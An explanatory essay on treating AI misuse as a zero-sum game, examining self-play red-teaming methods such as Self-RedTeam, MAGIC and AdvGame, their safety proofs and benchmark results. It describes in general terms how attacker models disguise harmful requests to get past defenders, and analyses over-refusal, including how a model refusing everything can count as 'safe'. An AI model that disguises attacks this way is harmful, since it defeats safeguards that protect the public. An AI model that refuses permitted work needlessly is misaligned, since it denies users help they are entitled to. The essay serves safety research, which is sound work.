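# Where the zero-sum model of AI safety fails to describe real misuse

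## What does it mean to treat AI safety as a zero-sum game?

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer whatever people type into it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies offer such models to the public, and a small share of users want help with fraud, weapons or breaking into computers. Researchers call this misuse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. The definition excludes accidents and models that pursue harmful ends of their own accord.

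Some methods for preventing misuse treat it as a problem in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The game has two players: an attacker who tries to get harmful help from a model, and a defender (the model in training, or the developer who deploys it) who tries to prevent that. It is zero-sum, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method based on this game, in which one model plays both sides. The misuse that deployed models face may not fit this description, and if it doesn't, the advice a defender can draw from game theory changes.

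### Refusal and its two errors

Safety training teaches a model that can already write fluently how to handle harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's traditional version as a yes-or-no boundary, in which the model complies fully with prompts it classifies as safe and refuses outright those it classifies as unsafe. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer might argue that its product is safe enough, lists refusal training alongside safeguards outside the model, including identity checks, temporary suspensions for suspicious accounts and eventually bans.

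A model that draws a yes-or-no boundary can err by helping with something harmful or by refusing a request it should have answered, which is called over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On the OR-Bench benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of benign prompts but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates under 1%, while Airavata-7B did poorly on both, with rates of 40.70% and 11.70%. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.032, which is almost zero.

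That result is hard to reconcile with an earlier one from Cui and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.89 between safety score and over-refusal across 32 systems. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that will not help people get around unjust rules, cites this figure. The two teams studied different models and probably measured somewhat different things. Al Hasan and Biswas count a harmless answer to a toxic prompt as safe, so a model can do well on their measure without refusing much. Even if the 0.89 correlation is more accurate for most models, a developer has to worry about both safety and over-refusal, while an attacker cares only about the first.

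Developers deliberately trade one error against the other. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the successor, Fable 5.1, because the model was better at hacking, and wrote that its filters would still block some benign uses out of caution.

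How much caution is enough depends on whom the developer expects to face. Security researchers write that expectation down as a threat model, a description of the attacker that typically covers their goals, knowledge and capabilities. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute without a threat model. For example, "this model is safe" could mean safe against a bored teenager or safe against a state laboratory. A zero-sum game is also a threat model, although people who use the zero-sum model do not always present it that way.

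### A game small enough to solve

A game in the mathematical sense consists of players, the strategies available to each, and payoffs. A strategy is a plan, which may include choosing at random with fixed odds. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome.

Suppose a developer can run only one slow, strict check, and each day applies it to requests about either fraud or hacking. An attacker picks one of the two subjects each day without knowing which one is being checked. The check always works. Unchecked help is worth 3 to the attacker for fraud and 6 for hacking. The table gives the attacker's payoff, and the developer's payoff is its negative.

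| | Attacker asks about fraud | Attacker asks about hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Developer checks fraud | 0 | 6 |
| Developer checks hacking | 3 | 0 |

If the developer always makes the same choice, an attacker who works it out can exploit it. If the developer always checks for hacking, the attacker turns to fraud and the developer loses 3 a day. If it always checks for fraud, the attacker turns to hacking and the developer loses 6 a day.

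Now suppose the developer checks hacking on a random share *x* of days. An attacker who asks about fraud gains 3*x* on average, and one who asks about hacking gains 6(1 − *x*). Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, solve games of this kind by equalising payoffs, which means finding the odds at which the opponent does equally well either way. Setting 3*x* = 6(1 − *x*) gives *x* = 2/3. The attacker then averages 2 a day whatever they ask about, which is better for the developer than either fixed choice. Knowing the odds does not help the attacker as long as they cannot see where the check is that day.

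The same calculation gives the attacker's odds. If the attacker asks about fraud on a share *y* of days, the developer loses 6(1 − *y*) when it checks fraud and 3*y* when it checks hacking. These losses are equal at *y* = 2/3, where each is again 2. When both players use these odds, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

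The developer can also reach this answer through a minimax or a maximin strategy, which start from different motives. A minimax strategy minimizes the attacker's best achievable payoff, so the developer chooses *x* to make the larger of 3*x* and 6(1 − *x*) as small as possible. A maximin strategy maximizes the developer's own worst payoff, so the developer chooses *x* to make the smaller of −3*x* and −6(1 − *x*) as large as possible. The second pair of numbers is the first with the signs reversed, so the two goals are equivalent here and both give *x* = 2/3. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the most that one player can guarantee winning equals the lowest limit that the other can guarantee on their losses.

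So far, each player has chosen without seeing the other's strategy. In a Stackelberg game, also called leader-follower play, a leader commits to a strategy first and a follower responds after observing it, much as an attacker might study a released product before trying anything. In the example, an attacker who has read the developer's policy of two days in three still averages 2. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that Nash, minimax, maximin and leader-follower reasoning all give the same answer in finite two-player zero-sum games. Most of the model's appeal is that the developer need not find out whether attackers study its defences in advance, or decide whether it is trying to frustrate them or to limit its own losses.

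### How little it takes to break the symmetry

The payoffs don't have to add up to zero for the zero-sum model to work, but the model runs into problems when their total varies from one outcome to another. If every attack reduced the attacker's payoff by 1, the total would be −1 in every outcome, and each player's best choices would stay the same. The reduction would start to matter if the attacker could also choose not to attack, because the total would then vary.

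Suppose a request about hacking takes time and skill that lower the attacker's payoff by 3, while a request about fraud takes no effort. The developer gets no benefit from the attacker's effort, so its own payoffs do not change. The attacker now averages 6(1 − *x*) − 3 from hacking and 3*x* from fraud, which are equal at *x* = 1/3. The minimax strategy therefore drops to checking hacking one day in three, which holds the attacker to an average of 1. The maximin strategy is still to check hacking two days in three. If the developer checks hacking one day in three, the attacker does equally well with either subject, but if they choose hacking, the developer loses an average of 4 a day, twice the maximum average loss under the maximin strategy.

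The other change removes the attacker's cost again and brings in people who are not in the table. Suppose the strict check on hacking also turns away security professionals with honest questions. Only the developer cares about them, so it alone loses something on each day it checks hacking, and the payoffs no longer cancel. If the developer values this loss at less than 6, the maximin and minimax strategies are both still to check hacking two days in three. If it values the loss at 7, the two strategies differ. Checking hacking two days in three exposes the developer to an average loss of about 6.7, whereas never checking it exposes the developer to a loss of at most 6, so its maximin strategy is never to check hacking. The minimax strategy does not depend on the developer's own payoffs, so it is still to check hacking two days in three.

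The same applies outside AI. Korzhyk and colleagues studied the games that airports and the US air marshals use to schedule guards, and report that the deployed versions are not zero-sum. An attacker may care about the cost of an attack or its propaganda value when neither matters much to the defender. In one of their examples, a single guard protects three targets that appeal equally to the attacker, but stopping an attack gains the defender 1, 2 or 3, depending on the target. Minimax splits the guard's time evenly. Maximin gives the targets 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of the time, so the guard spends the most time on the target where stopping an attack gains the defender the least.

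### What the description assumes

To call misuse a zero-sum game is to make at least four assumptions about it.

1. There is one attacker and one defender. A single opponent with a single set of aims stands in for everyone who might misuse the model, and honest users are not players.
2. The payoffs are exact opposites. Whatever the attacker gains from an answer, the developer loses in the same measure, and neither cares about anything else.
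3. Attacks are free. Time, skill, money and the risk of a ban do not enter the attacker's payoff. Yet when *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses how developers can test their own safeguards, it warns that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers did, which treats effort as something that varies and matters.
4. Harm can be read off the request and the response. This assumption comes from practice more than from the mathematics, since whoever scores an exchange in training usually has only the text to go on. Yuan and colleagues give a case that strains it: two wordings of the same technical question about igniting a material common in fireworks. OpenAI's model o3 answered the neutral wording in full and refused the blunter one, though the information was identical and either person could have been planning a display or an attack.

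Any of the four can fail while the others hold, and the sections that follow test them separately.

How much a failure of the zero-sum model matters depends on what the model is for. One use is in training, where a judge (a model that scores prompts and responses) assigns rewards. Designers may make the two sides' rewards opposites simply because training goes better that way. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) gives this reason. Its judge rates each response from 1 to 5, and the opposing rewards are meant to keep training stable and stop both sides from scoring better at once. This reasoning doesn't require real criminals to want the exact opposite of what developers want, so the test is whether the trained model withstands attacks.

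The other use of the zero-sum model is to describe the threat. Used this way, the model is a set of claims about people, and benchmark results cannot settle whether those claims are true. Testing them requires evidence about who attacks, what they want, what resources an attack takes and what alternatives they have.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) rejects the zero-sum model even as a tool. It argues that safety games are "inherently nonzero-sum" because the two sides have distinct goals that are not perfectly opposed, and it proposes a different way to train. It also objects to having one model play both sides, arguing that shared parameters can entangle the two objectives so much that the model refuses to produce harmful attacks when it plays the attacker. This second objection would hold even if the game were exactly zero-sum, and experiments can settle it.

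The two uses are easy to confuse, especially when a training method comes with a proof. A theorem about the training game covers only the players and payoffs that the game's designers specified. Someone who cites it as a guarantee about public use is making all four assumptions without arguing for any of them.

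## What does the safety guarantee of self-play training prove?

Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender in their training method, Self-RedTeam, reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. No benchmark could support a claim that strong. But the theorem applies only at an equilibrium, which the published models have not reached, and a model that refused every request would also meet the theorem's standard of safety.

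In *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Jaques (2025), a co-author of the method, argues for self-play training. She points out that over a billion people use language models every week without any guarantee that the models are safe. Developers usually search a fixed model for weaknesses and then pass the successful attacks to another team to train on, which in her view keeps turning up the same few weaknesses. If the attacker and defender learn at the same time, the defender closes each gap soon after the attacker finds it. The attacker then has to look elsewhere, so the search should eventually cover the whole space of attacks. She adds that because the game is zero-sum, standard results guarantee that an equilibrium exists and that the defender is safe there. She presents this as a step in the right direction and does not say that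 current models are provably safe.

### One round of training

Self-RedTeam uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Each round begins with a seed prompt from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and benign requests. Liu and colleagues used 26,000 seeds, half of them harmful. The benign seeds often resemble harmful ones. For example, one harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and its benign counterpart asks for one that reads public files.

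Half of the harmful seeds and half of the benign ones go straight to the defender, and the attacker rewrites the rest. It tries to make harmful seeds harder to recognise without changing their aim, and to make benign seeds look suspicious while keeping them harmless. The defender then replies. Both players reason before they write, and neither sees the other's reasoning.

The judge is WildGuard, a smaller language model that classifies text. It gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless response and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains another fixed amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses that amount if it does the reverse. Liu and colleagues write the two amounts as variables. Wen, He and colleagues (2026),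 in *MAGIC*, a later method with almost the same rewards, set them at 1 and 0.5, which gives these scores for the defender:

| Prompt and response | Harm | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, refused | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful prompt, harmless answer | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful prompt, harmful answer | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Benign prompt, harmless answer | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Benign prompt, refused | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
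| Benign prompt, harmful answer | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The attacker's score is the negative of each total, so an attacker scores higher by provoking a needless refusal than by getting a useful answer to a benign question. Fraudsters don't have that preference, but it gives the defender practice at avoiding needless refusals. The rewards also favour flat refusals, because a defender that meets a harmful prompt with a harmless answer, such as general safety advice, scores 1 point less than one that declines.

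Two further rewards are outside the zero-sum part. Both players earn one for keeping to the required format, and the attacker earns one when the judge gives its rewrite the same label as the seed. Without the reward for keeping the label, the attacker could turn every benign seed into a harmful request, and the defender could do well by refusing everything.

One model plays both roles, with different instructions for each. This saves the memory a second model would need, and Liu and colleagues also want the model to find and correct its own blind spots. But a habit learned in one role can carry over to the other. Llama-3.1-8B refused to write about 25% of the requested attacks, while the Qwen models refused less than 0.11%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's known tendency to over-refuse, and report that its defences still improved.

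### What the training achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five models, including a version of Llama with its safety training removed. The table gives results before and after Self-RedTeam. The harmful and benign requests are disguised prompts from WildJailbreak, and the multi-turn attacks spread over several exchanges.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Benign requests answered | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
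|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 76% → 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | not reported |

These improvements are large, but smaller than the headline figure. Jaques reports up to 95% fewer harmful outputs and only 5% more refusals. The 95% matches Llama-3.1-8B's result on undisguised harmful requests in another test, WildGuardTest, where the attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On the disguised requests in the table, the same model's rate fell by 68%. The 5% is close to that model's drop in compliance with benign requests, but the drop was 19% for the version without prior safety training.

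To test whether it matters that the attacker learns, Liu and colleagues also trained the defender alone on fixed prompts. In the main comparison, both kinds of training included ordinary practice on example answers, which protects the quality of conversation. Disguised harmful requests succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 37.2% of the time after self-play and 50.5% after defender-only training. Self-play without the example answers lowered the rate to 27.2%, but the resulting model scored 21.0 on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows ordinary instructions, compared with 38.1 when the example answers were included.

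Self-play's advantage over defender-only training varies by model. Liu and colleagues report nine measures of how a model handles harmful requests. Self-play did better on eight for Qwen2.5-3B and on seven each for Qwen2.5-14B and the stripped Llama, but on only three for Qwen2.5-7B and two for the standard Llama. Many of these differences are tiny. The only sizeable advantage that appears in all five models is on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training seeds. Training against an attacker that also learns probably helps, but part of the gain may come from practice on similar material.

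Self-play did produce more varied attacks. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks relied on a single tactic, while under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. This supports Jaques's claim that a changing defender forces the attacker to keep searching for new attacks, though four or five tactics in regular use fall far short of covering all possible attacks.

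Multi-turn attacks remain the clearest weakness. The test used 50 harmful aims, with ten plans for each, so the drop from 76% to 66% for Qwen2.5-14B means that 33 aims succeeded instead of 38. Chance could explain a difference of that size. In Wen and colleagues' own multi-turn test on Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam lowered the share of aims that succeeded from 94.9% to 89.9%, but the share of individual attempts that succeeded barely changed, from 50.7% to 50.4%. These small gains are not very surprising, since Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges.

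OpenAI has since applied self-play on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained against many defenders at once and used to train GPT-5.6. The paper still states that robustness "remains far from solved".

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a simpler game than the one used in training. The attacker sends a prompt *x*, the defender gives a response *y*, and the judge assigns a score *r*(*x*, *y*) between −1 and 1. An unsafe response scores −1, and every safe response scores 0 or more. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it scores 0. The defender's objective is to maximize the average score, and the attacker's is to minimize it.

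Let *V*(*A*, *D*) be the defender's average score when the attacker uses strategy *A* and the defender uses strategy *D*. Liu and colleagues argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that *A\** and *D\** form a Nash equilibrium, but *D\** gives an unsafe response to some prompt *x*₀. That response scores −1.
2. An attacker who sent *x*₀ every time would hold the defender to an average of −1.
3. At an equilibrium, the attacker cannot lower the defender's score by changing strategy. The equilibrium score *V*(*A\**, *D\**) must therefore already be −1 or less.
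4. Now take a defender that refuses everything. It never scores below 0, so its average against *A\** is at least 0.
5. The defender could thus raise its average from −1 to at least 0 by refusing everything. That cannot happen at an equilibrium, so the supposition in line 1 is false, and *D\** is safe on every prompt.

The proof is short because it uses only two facts about the game. One, which line 3 requires, is that the attacker wants whatever hurts the defender. If the attacker instead cared only about fraud, a defender that refused every request about fraud but answered dangerous questions about hacking could be part of an equilibrium. This attacker would never ask about hacking, so the defender would never be penalized for its mistake. Liu and colleagues' guarantee therefore depends on the zero-sum assumption and would not automatically carry over to attackers with goals of their own.

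The other fact is that the defender can always refuse, and a refusal never scores below 0. Line 4 uses no other fact about the defender, so the model does not have to understand why a request is dangerous or be able to tell a chemist from a poisoner.

### A model that refuses everything

A model that refuses everything is safe on every prompt in the theorem's sense, since it never scores below 0. It can also be part of an equilibrium, although the scores reward helpful answers. Suppose the attacker always sends a request for which refusing is the best response, and the defender refuses every prompt and scores 0. The defender cannot do better on the prompt it receives, and the attacker cannot do better by sending a different one, because the defender would refuse that too. The defender would refuse even a simple question about cooking, but this doesn't affect its score because the attacker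 never sends one.

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, with Liu and Jaques among the co-authors) proves a similar result for whole conversations. In its game, the defender scores −1 if a malicious conversation ends in harm and 0 otherwise. Refusing everything guarantees the highest possible score, so it is a maximin strategy, and it forms an equilibrium with any attacker strategy that is a best response to it. The paper extends an observation about single exchanges from *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) and concludes that an equilibrium by itself does not show whether a defender is useful. It proposes looking instead, among defenders that never fail, for the one that is most helpful to honest users in the worst case.

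Self-RedTeam's training guards against this outcome by including benign prompts. With the scores in the table of rewards and equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, a defender that refuses everything averages 1, whereas one that refuses only the harmful prompts averages 1.5. Training therefore encourages the defender to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. But this incentive comes from the benign prompts and the refusal reward, and the theorem would hold without either.

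Models can still drift somewhat towards refusal even when training includes benign prompts. In the experiments in *Reflections and Fragments*, self-play lowered the attack success rate of Qwen3.6-35B on WildJailbreak from 15.4% to 7.3%, while refusals of benign prompts rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. Gemma4-26B's attack success rate fell less, from 42.1% to 36.2%, and its refusals of benign prompts rose more, from 0.1% to 10.6%.

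### A gap in the constrained version

The game used in training includes rewards for format and faithful rewriting that the game in the theorem lacks. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues try to connect the two by treating the extra rewards as rules about which strategies the players may use. The attacker must remain capable of producing benign prompts, and the defender must not refuse benign queries. Hard rules are impractical for a neural network, so training uses penalties instead. Liu and colleagues argue that large enough penalties come close to the same result, and they conclude that the theorem applies "verbatim" to the game with rules.

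The proof does not establish the safety guarantee, because line 4 relies on a defender that refuses everything, and the rules forbid that defender. An equilibrium in the constrained game means only that no permitted strategy would do better, so a forbidden strategy can do better without contradicting the equilibrium.

The paper does not discuss this gap, and the analysis in the rest of this subsection does not come from it. A small example shows that the gap can matter. Suppose the judge labels a prompt benign but labels every answer other than a refusal harmful. The rules forbid the defender from refusing, so every answer it can give is unsafe. The attacker sends this prompt every time, the defender scores −1, and neither can improve its score. The constrained game therefore has an equilibrium in which the defender is unsafe, which the theorem is supposed to rule out.

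The missing assumption is that at least one permitted strategy is safe on every prompt. This requires every prompt that the defender may not refuse to have some harmless answer. With this assumption, the safe strategy can replace blanket refusal in line 4, and the proof again reaches a contradiction.

Line 2 also needs repair, because it uses an attacker who sends the same prompt every time, and the rules may forbid that attacker too. Suppose that half of all prompts must be benign, that the defender averages *B* on those, and that it gives an unsafe response to some harmful prompt. An attacker who uses this prompt for the harmful half and doesn't change the benign half limits the defender's average score to (*B* − 1)/2, so the equilibrium score can be no higher. But a defender that kept its benign answers and responded safely to all harmful prompts would average at least *B*/2. It would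 gain at least half a point by switching, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium. If the unsafe response is to a benign prompt, the same argument works with the two halves swapped.

Both repairs work only if the text of a prompt determines whether the defender may refuse it. That condition fails for dual-use requests, and it can fail in ordinary conversation too. La Malfa and colleagues consider a message that is innocent in one conversation but completes a harmful project in another. They prove that a defender who sees only the latest message cannot both answer it for the honest user and rule out harm from the malicious one. Letting the defender see a fixed number of past messages does not solve the problem in general, because the relevant message may have come earlier. If the rules required such a defender to help the honest user, no permitted strategy would be safe.

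A simpler fix is to penalize needless refusal, as the actual rewards do, rather than forbid it. With a reward of 1 for harmlessness and 0.5 for correct refusals, a defender that refuses everything scores 1.5 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on benign ones. It never scores below 0, so it can serve as the fallback again. This works only if the reward for harmlessness is larger than the reward for correct refusals. If it were smaller, refusing a benign prompt would score below 0 and a harmful answer to a benign prompt would score above 0, so a positive score would no longer mean that a response was safe. A designer who restores this fallback also accepts that the guarantee does not rule out a model that refuses everything.

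### Safe on average or safe every time

A different objection, from Wen and colleagues, is that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses, but the proof treats the defender's response to each prompt as fixed.

Suppose that at equilibrium the attacker always sends a request that the defender refuses, which gives the defender a score of 0. On some other prompt, the defender would give an excellent answer worth 0.5 nine times in ten and a harmful answer worth −1 otherwise. Switching to that prompt would raise the defender's average score to 0.35, so the attacker has no reason to do it. The defender also gains nothing by improving its answers to a prompt the attacker never sends. The equilibrium therefore holds even though one in ten responses to that prompt would be harmful.

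The objection depends on how the judge scores responses. Liu and colleagues let good answers score above 0 because they want the model to be useful, so good answers can offset a harmful one and the average can still be 0. If safe responses could never score above 0, nothing could offset a harmful one, and an average of 0 would mean that every response was safe.

Wen and colleagues close this gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium. They treat the exchange as a sequential game, in which the defender sees the attacker's prompt before responding. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender's strategy must be the best possible response to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. They assume, as Liu and colleagues do, that each prompt has a refusal or other safe response that scores at least 0, so the best response must also score at least 0. A defender that sometimes gave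 a lower-scoring response could raise its average by dropping it, so at equilibrium it gives only top-scoring responses, all of which are safe.

This version rules out the defender in the example. It also rules out a model that refuses everything, provided that at least one prompt has a helpful answer that scores higher than a refusal. If scores depend only on harm, a model that refuses everything still qualifies.

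Wen and colleagues' proof does not use the attacker's goals, so it would work just as well if attackers wanted money or fame, or if there were no attackers. This makes the result much more general than Liu and colleagues', but it requires assuming that the defender gives the best response to every prompt, that a safe response is always available, and that unsafe responses score below it. Together, these assumptions almost amount to assuming that the defender is safe. The hard part is training a model to respond this way, and the theorem does not show how. A model that samples its words in the usual way also gives a small probability to nearly every possible response, so it could approach this equilibrium but not reach it exactly.

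Unlike Self-RedTeam, MAGIC uses separate models for the attacker and defender, and trains them in turns, keeping one fixed while the other learns. Wen and colleagues argue that training a shared model for both roles produces conflicting updates to its parameters. They also train the attacker beforehand, because a safety-trained model often refuses to play that role.

MAGIC does better than Self-RedTeam on most safety measures. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate on disguised requests in WildGuardTest was 36.5% originally, 25.5% after Self-RedTeam and 2.3% after MAGIC. On WildJailbreak, the rates were 70.1%, 44.2% and 19.8%. However, the judge in these tests was Qwen3Guard, which MAGIC had also used in training, while Self-RedTeam had trained with WildGuard. When GPT-4o judged responses on the HarmBench benchmark, the differences were smaller. Undisguised requests succeeded 25.6% of the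 time originally, 19.4% after Self-RedTeam and 13.4% after MAGIC. Against the strongest of five automated attack methods, the rates were 75.0%, 66.9% and 54.7%. MAGIC still did better than Self-RedTeam, but some of its lead in the other tests may come from having trained with the same judge.

MAGIC also did somewhat better against attacks over several turns, where attackers achieved 85.4% of their aims, compared with 89.9% against Self-RedTeam. The larger Qwen2.5-14B lost more helpfulness in becoming safer. It answered 88.8% of the benign prompts in XSTest, a test for over-refusal, down from 93.6%, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 38.1 to 31.0.

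The most informative comparison may be with a Qwen2.5-7B model that Wen and colleagues trained on plain harmful prompts, with no attacker. Disguised harmful requests succeeded against it only 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for full MAGIC, but it answered only 49.6% of disguised benign requests, compared with 96.8% for MAGIC. A defender trained against a fixed attacker also reached 12.7%, and answered 91.6% of the disguised benign requests. In this experiment, the model trained against a learning attacker was better than the other two at recognising honest requests but was not the safest, and neither theorem covers its advantage in recognising honest requests.

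### Whether training gets there

Neither theorem proves that training will reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say so in their appendix, and Jaques states the same condition in a talk. Wen and colleagues consider an exact solution generally intractable for large language models because there are so many possible responses, and their method only approximates one. La Malfa and colleagues leave convergence guarantees for multi-turn self-play to future work.

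Liu and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that the defender's share of harmless responses settles near 100% during training. But their defender-only model was also nearly perfect in training, which they attribute to overfitting because it did worse on new attacks. So a defender can do well against its current opponent without being near an equilibrium.

The benchmark results show more decisively that the trained model had not reached the theorem's equilibrium. At that equilibrium, no prompt would produce a response that the judge classifies as harmful. After Self-RedTeam training, 37.2% of disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak still succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B, as measured by the same judge used in training. The model might have been near the equilibrium of a narrower game, limited to prompts that its own attacker could write, but the guarantee would then cover only those prompts.

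*DACE* (2026), a method that builds on MAGIC, gives two reasons why training stalls. The attacker settles on a few tactics that earn high rewards, and the defender loses its ability to handle attacks that no longer appear in training. DACE therefore rewards the attacker for variety and brings old attacks back into the defender's training. If the defender does lose this ability, Jaques's argument that the search will eventually cover every attack is weaker, because attacks the defender had learned to handle can succeed again.

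Even at an equilibrium, "safe" would mean safe according to the judge. If the judge misses a harmful response, training rewards the defender and penalises the attacker, so neither has an incentive to find more cases like it. Liu and colleagues have evidence that the gains don't depend entirely on using WildGuard as the judge. For example, under a different judge, one automated attack method's success rate against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. But judges can disagree widely. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B had an attack success rate on WildJailbreak of 86.4% in Liu and colleagues' tests with WildGuard and 70.1% in Wen and colleagues' tests with Qwen3Guard. On WildGuardTest, the rate was lower with WildGuard (30.3%) than with Qwen3Guard (36.5%). Wen and colleagues followed the same testing procedure, so most of the difference probably comes from the judges. A model could meet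 the theorem's safety guarantee under one judge and still give responses that the other would classify as harmful.

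## Do attackers gain exactly what developers lose?

Attackers usually don't gain exactly what developers lose. A fraudster who gets a convincing scam letter out of a model gains money, and the developer loses some reputation. When the same model refuses to answer a nurse's honest question about drug doses, the developer loses again, but the fraudster gains nothing. Theorists who use the zero-sum model often don't take it literally. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) studies a model that advises two opponents without information about which one is asking, and assumes that the attacker's only goal is to hurt the defender. The paper makes this assumption to define helpfulness and harmfulness precisely, and does not claim that most real interactions are zero-sum.

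It is harder to tell whether the mismatch harms training. AdvGame, a training method that drops the zero-sum assumption, beats Self-RedTeam by a wide margin on most safety tests, but experiments in the AdvGame paper suggest that much of the margin comes from other changes.

### A fraudster, a vandal and a developer

The payoffs in this table are invented. The fraudster wants money, while the vandal wants to hurt the developer and so counts each of the developer's losses as a gain.

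| Outcome | Fraudster | Vandal | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working help with a fraud | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| An offensive rant of no practical use | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Gibberish in reply to a harmful request | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Refusal of a harmful request | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal of an honest question | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The vandal gains exactly what the developer loses, as the zero-sum model assumes. The fraudster's and developer's payoffs sum to zero only when the AI model gives working help or refuses a harmful request. Someone who provokes rants for amusement falls between the vandal and the fraudster, because they enjoy the rant but don't care whether a stranger's honest question goes unanswered. Someone looking for dangerous information has much the same payoffs as the fraudster.

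The zero-sum model fails because some outcomes matter to the developer and not to the fraudster. A difference only in the size of their gains and losses wouldn't be a problem. If the developer always lost ten times what the fraudster gained, dividing the developer's payoffs by ten would make the game zero-sum without changing anyone's best choice.

Suppose an attacker can send one of two prompts. The first always produces gibberish, and the second produces working help one time in ten and a refusal otherwise. The vandal prefers the first prompt, which is worth 1 each time, to the second, which is worth 0.5 on average. The fraudster prefers the second because gibberish is worth nothing to them. A developer that trains against the vandal therefore starts by training on a prompt that no fraudster would send.

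If training continued long enough, the defender would stop producing gibberish and the vandal would switch to the second prompt. A defender that gives the vandal nothing also gives the fraudster nothing, so a guarantee like Liu and colleagues' can cover fraudsters even though the theorem's attacker behaves like a vandal. But real training stops well before equilibrium, so it matters which weaknesses the attacker looks for first.

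### The gibberish problem

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which introduces AdvGame, makes a similar argument against zero-sum training. AdvGame trains the defender to comply with benign requests and to deflect harmful ones by engaging with the question and offering safe, related information. Under the judge's instructions, an excellent deflection scores 8 to 10 out of 10, a flat refusal scores 3 to 5, and both unreadable text and a response that carries out a harmful request score 0 to 2.

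In AdvGame, the attacker's score rises with the defender's compliance when the original request is harmful, and with deflection when it is benign. Self-RedTeam instead reverses the defender's score for the attacker. If AdvGame did the same, its attacker would do about as well by provoking gibberish as by getting harmful help. The AdvGame paper argues that this would make the attacker's task too easy and that the resulting defender would not be robust. The next table shows how AdvGame's scoring works for a harmful request, using scores chosen to fit the judge's scale.

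| Response to a harmful request | Defender's score | Attacker's score if reversed | Attacker's score if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Safe, related information | 9 | −9 | 0 |

When the goals are swapped, gibberish benefits neither side, so the attacker has to look for real harm. This is closer to how a fraudster behaves, but AdvGame's attacker still differs from one because, like Self-RedTeam's, it also earns a reward when the defender fails to answer an honest question.

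The gibberish problem depends heavily on what the judge measures, and it applies less to Self-RedTeam than the paper suggests. Under the rewards in the previous section, Self-RedTeam's attacker earns 1.5 points for a harmful answer to a harmful prompt. It would earn −0.5 for gibberish, assuming WildGuard labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. On a benign prompt, gibberish would earn the defender the maximum reward. The rewards therefore give the attacker little incentive to elicit gibberish, although they give the defender too little incentive to avoid it. The judge in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* rates how far a response serves the prohibited intent, so gibberish would probably earn the attacker little there too.

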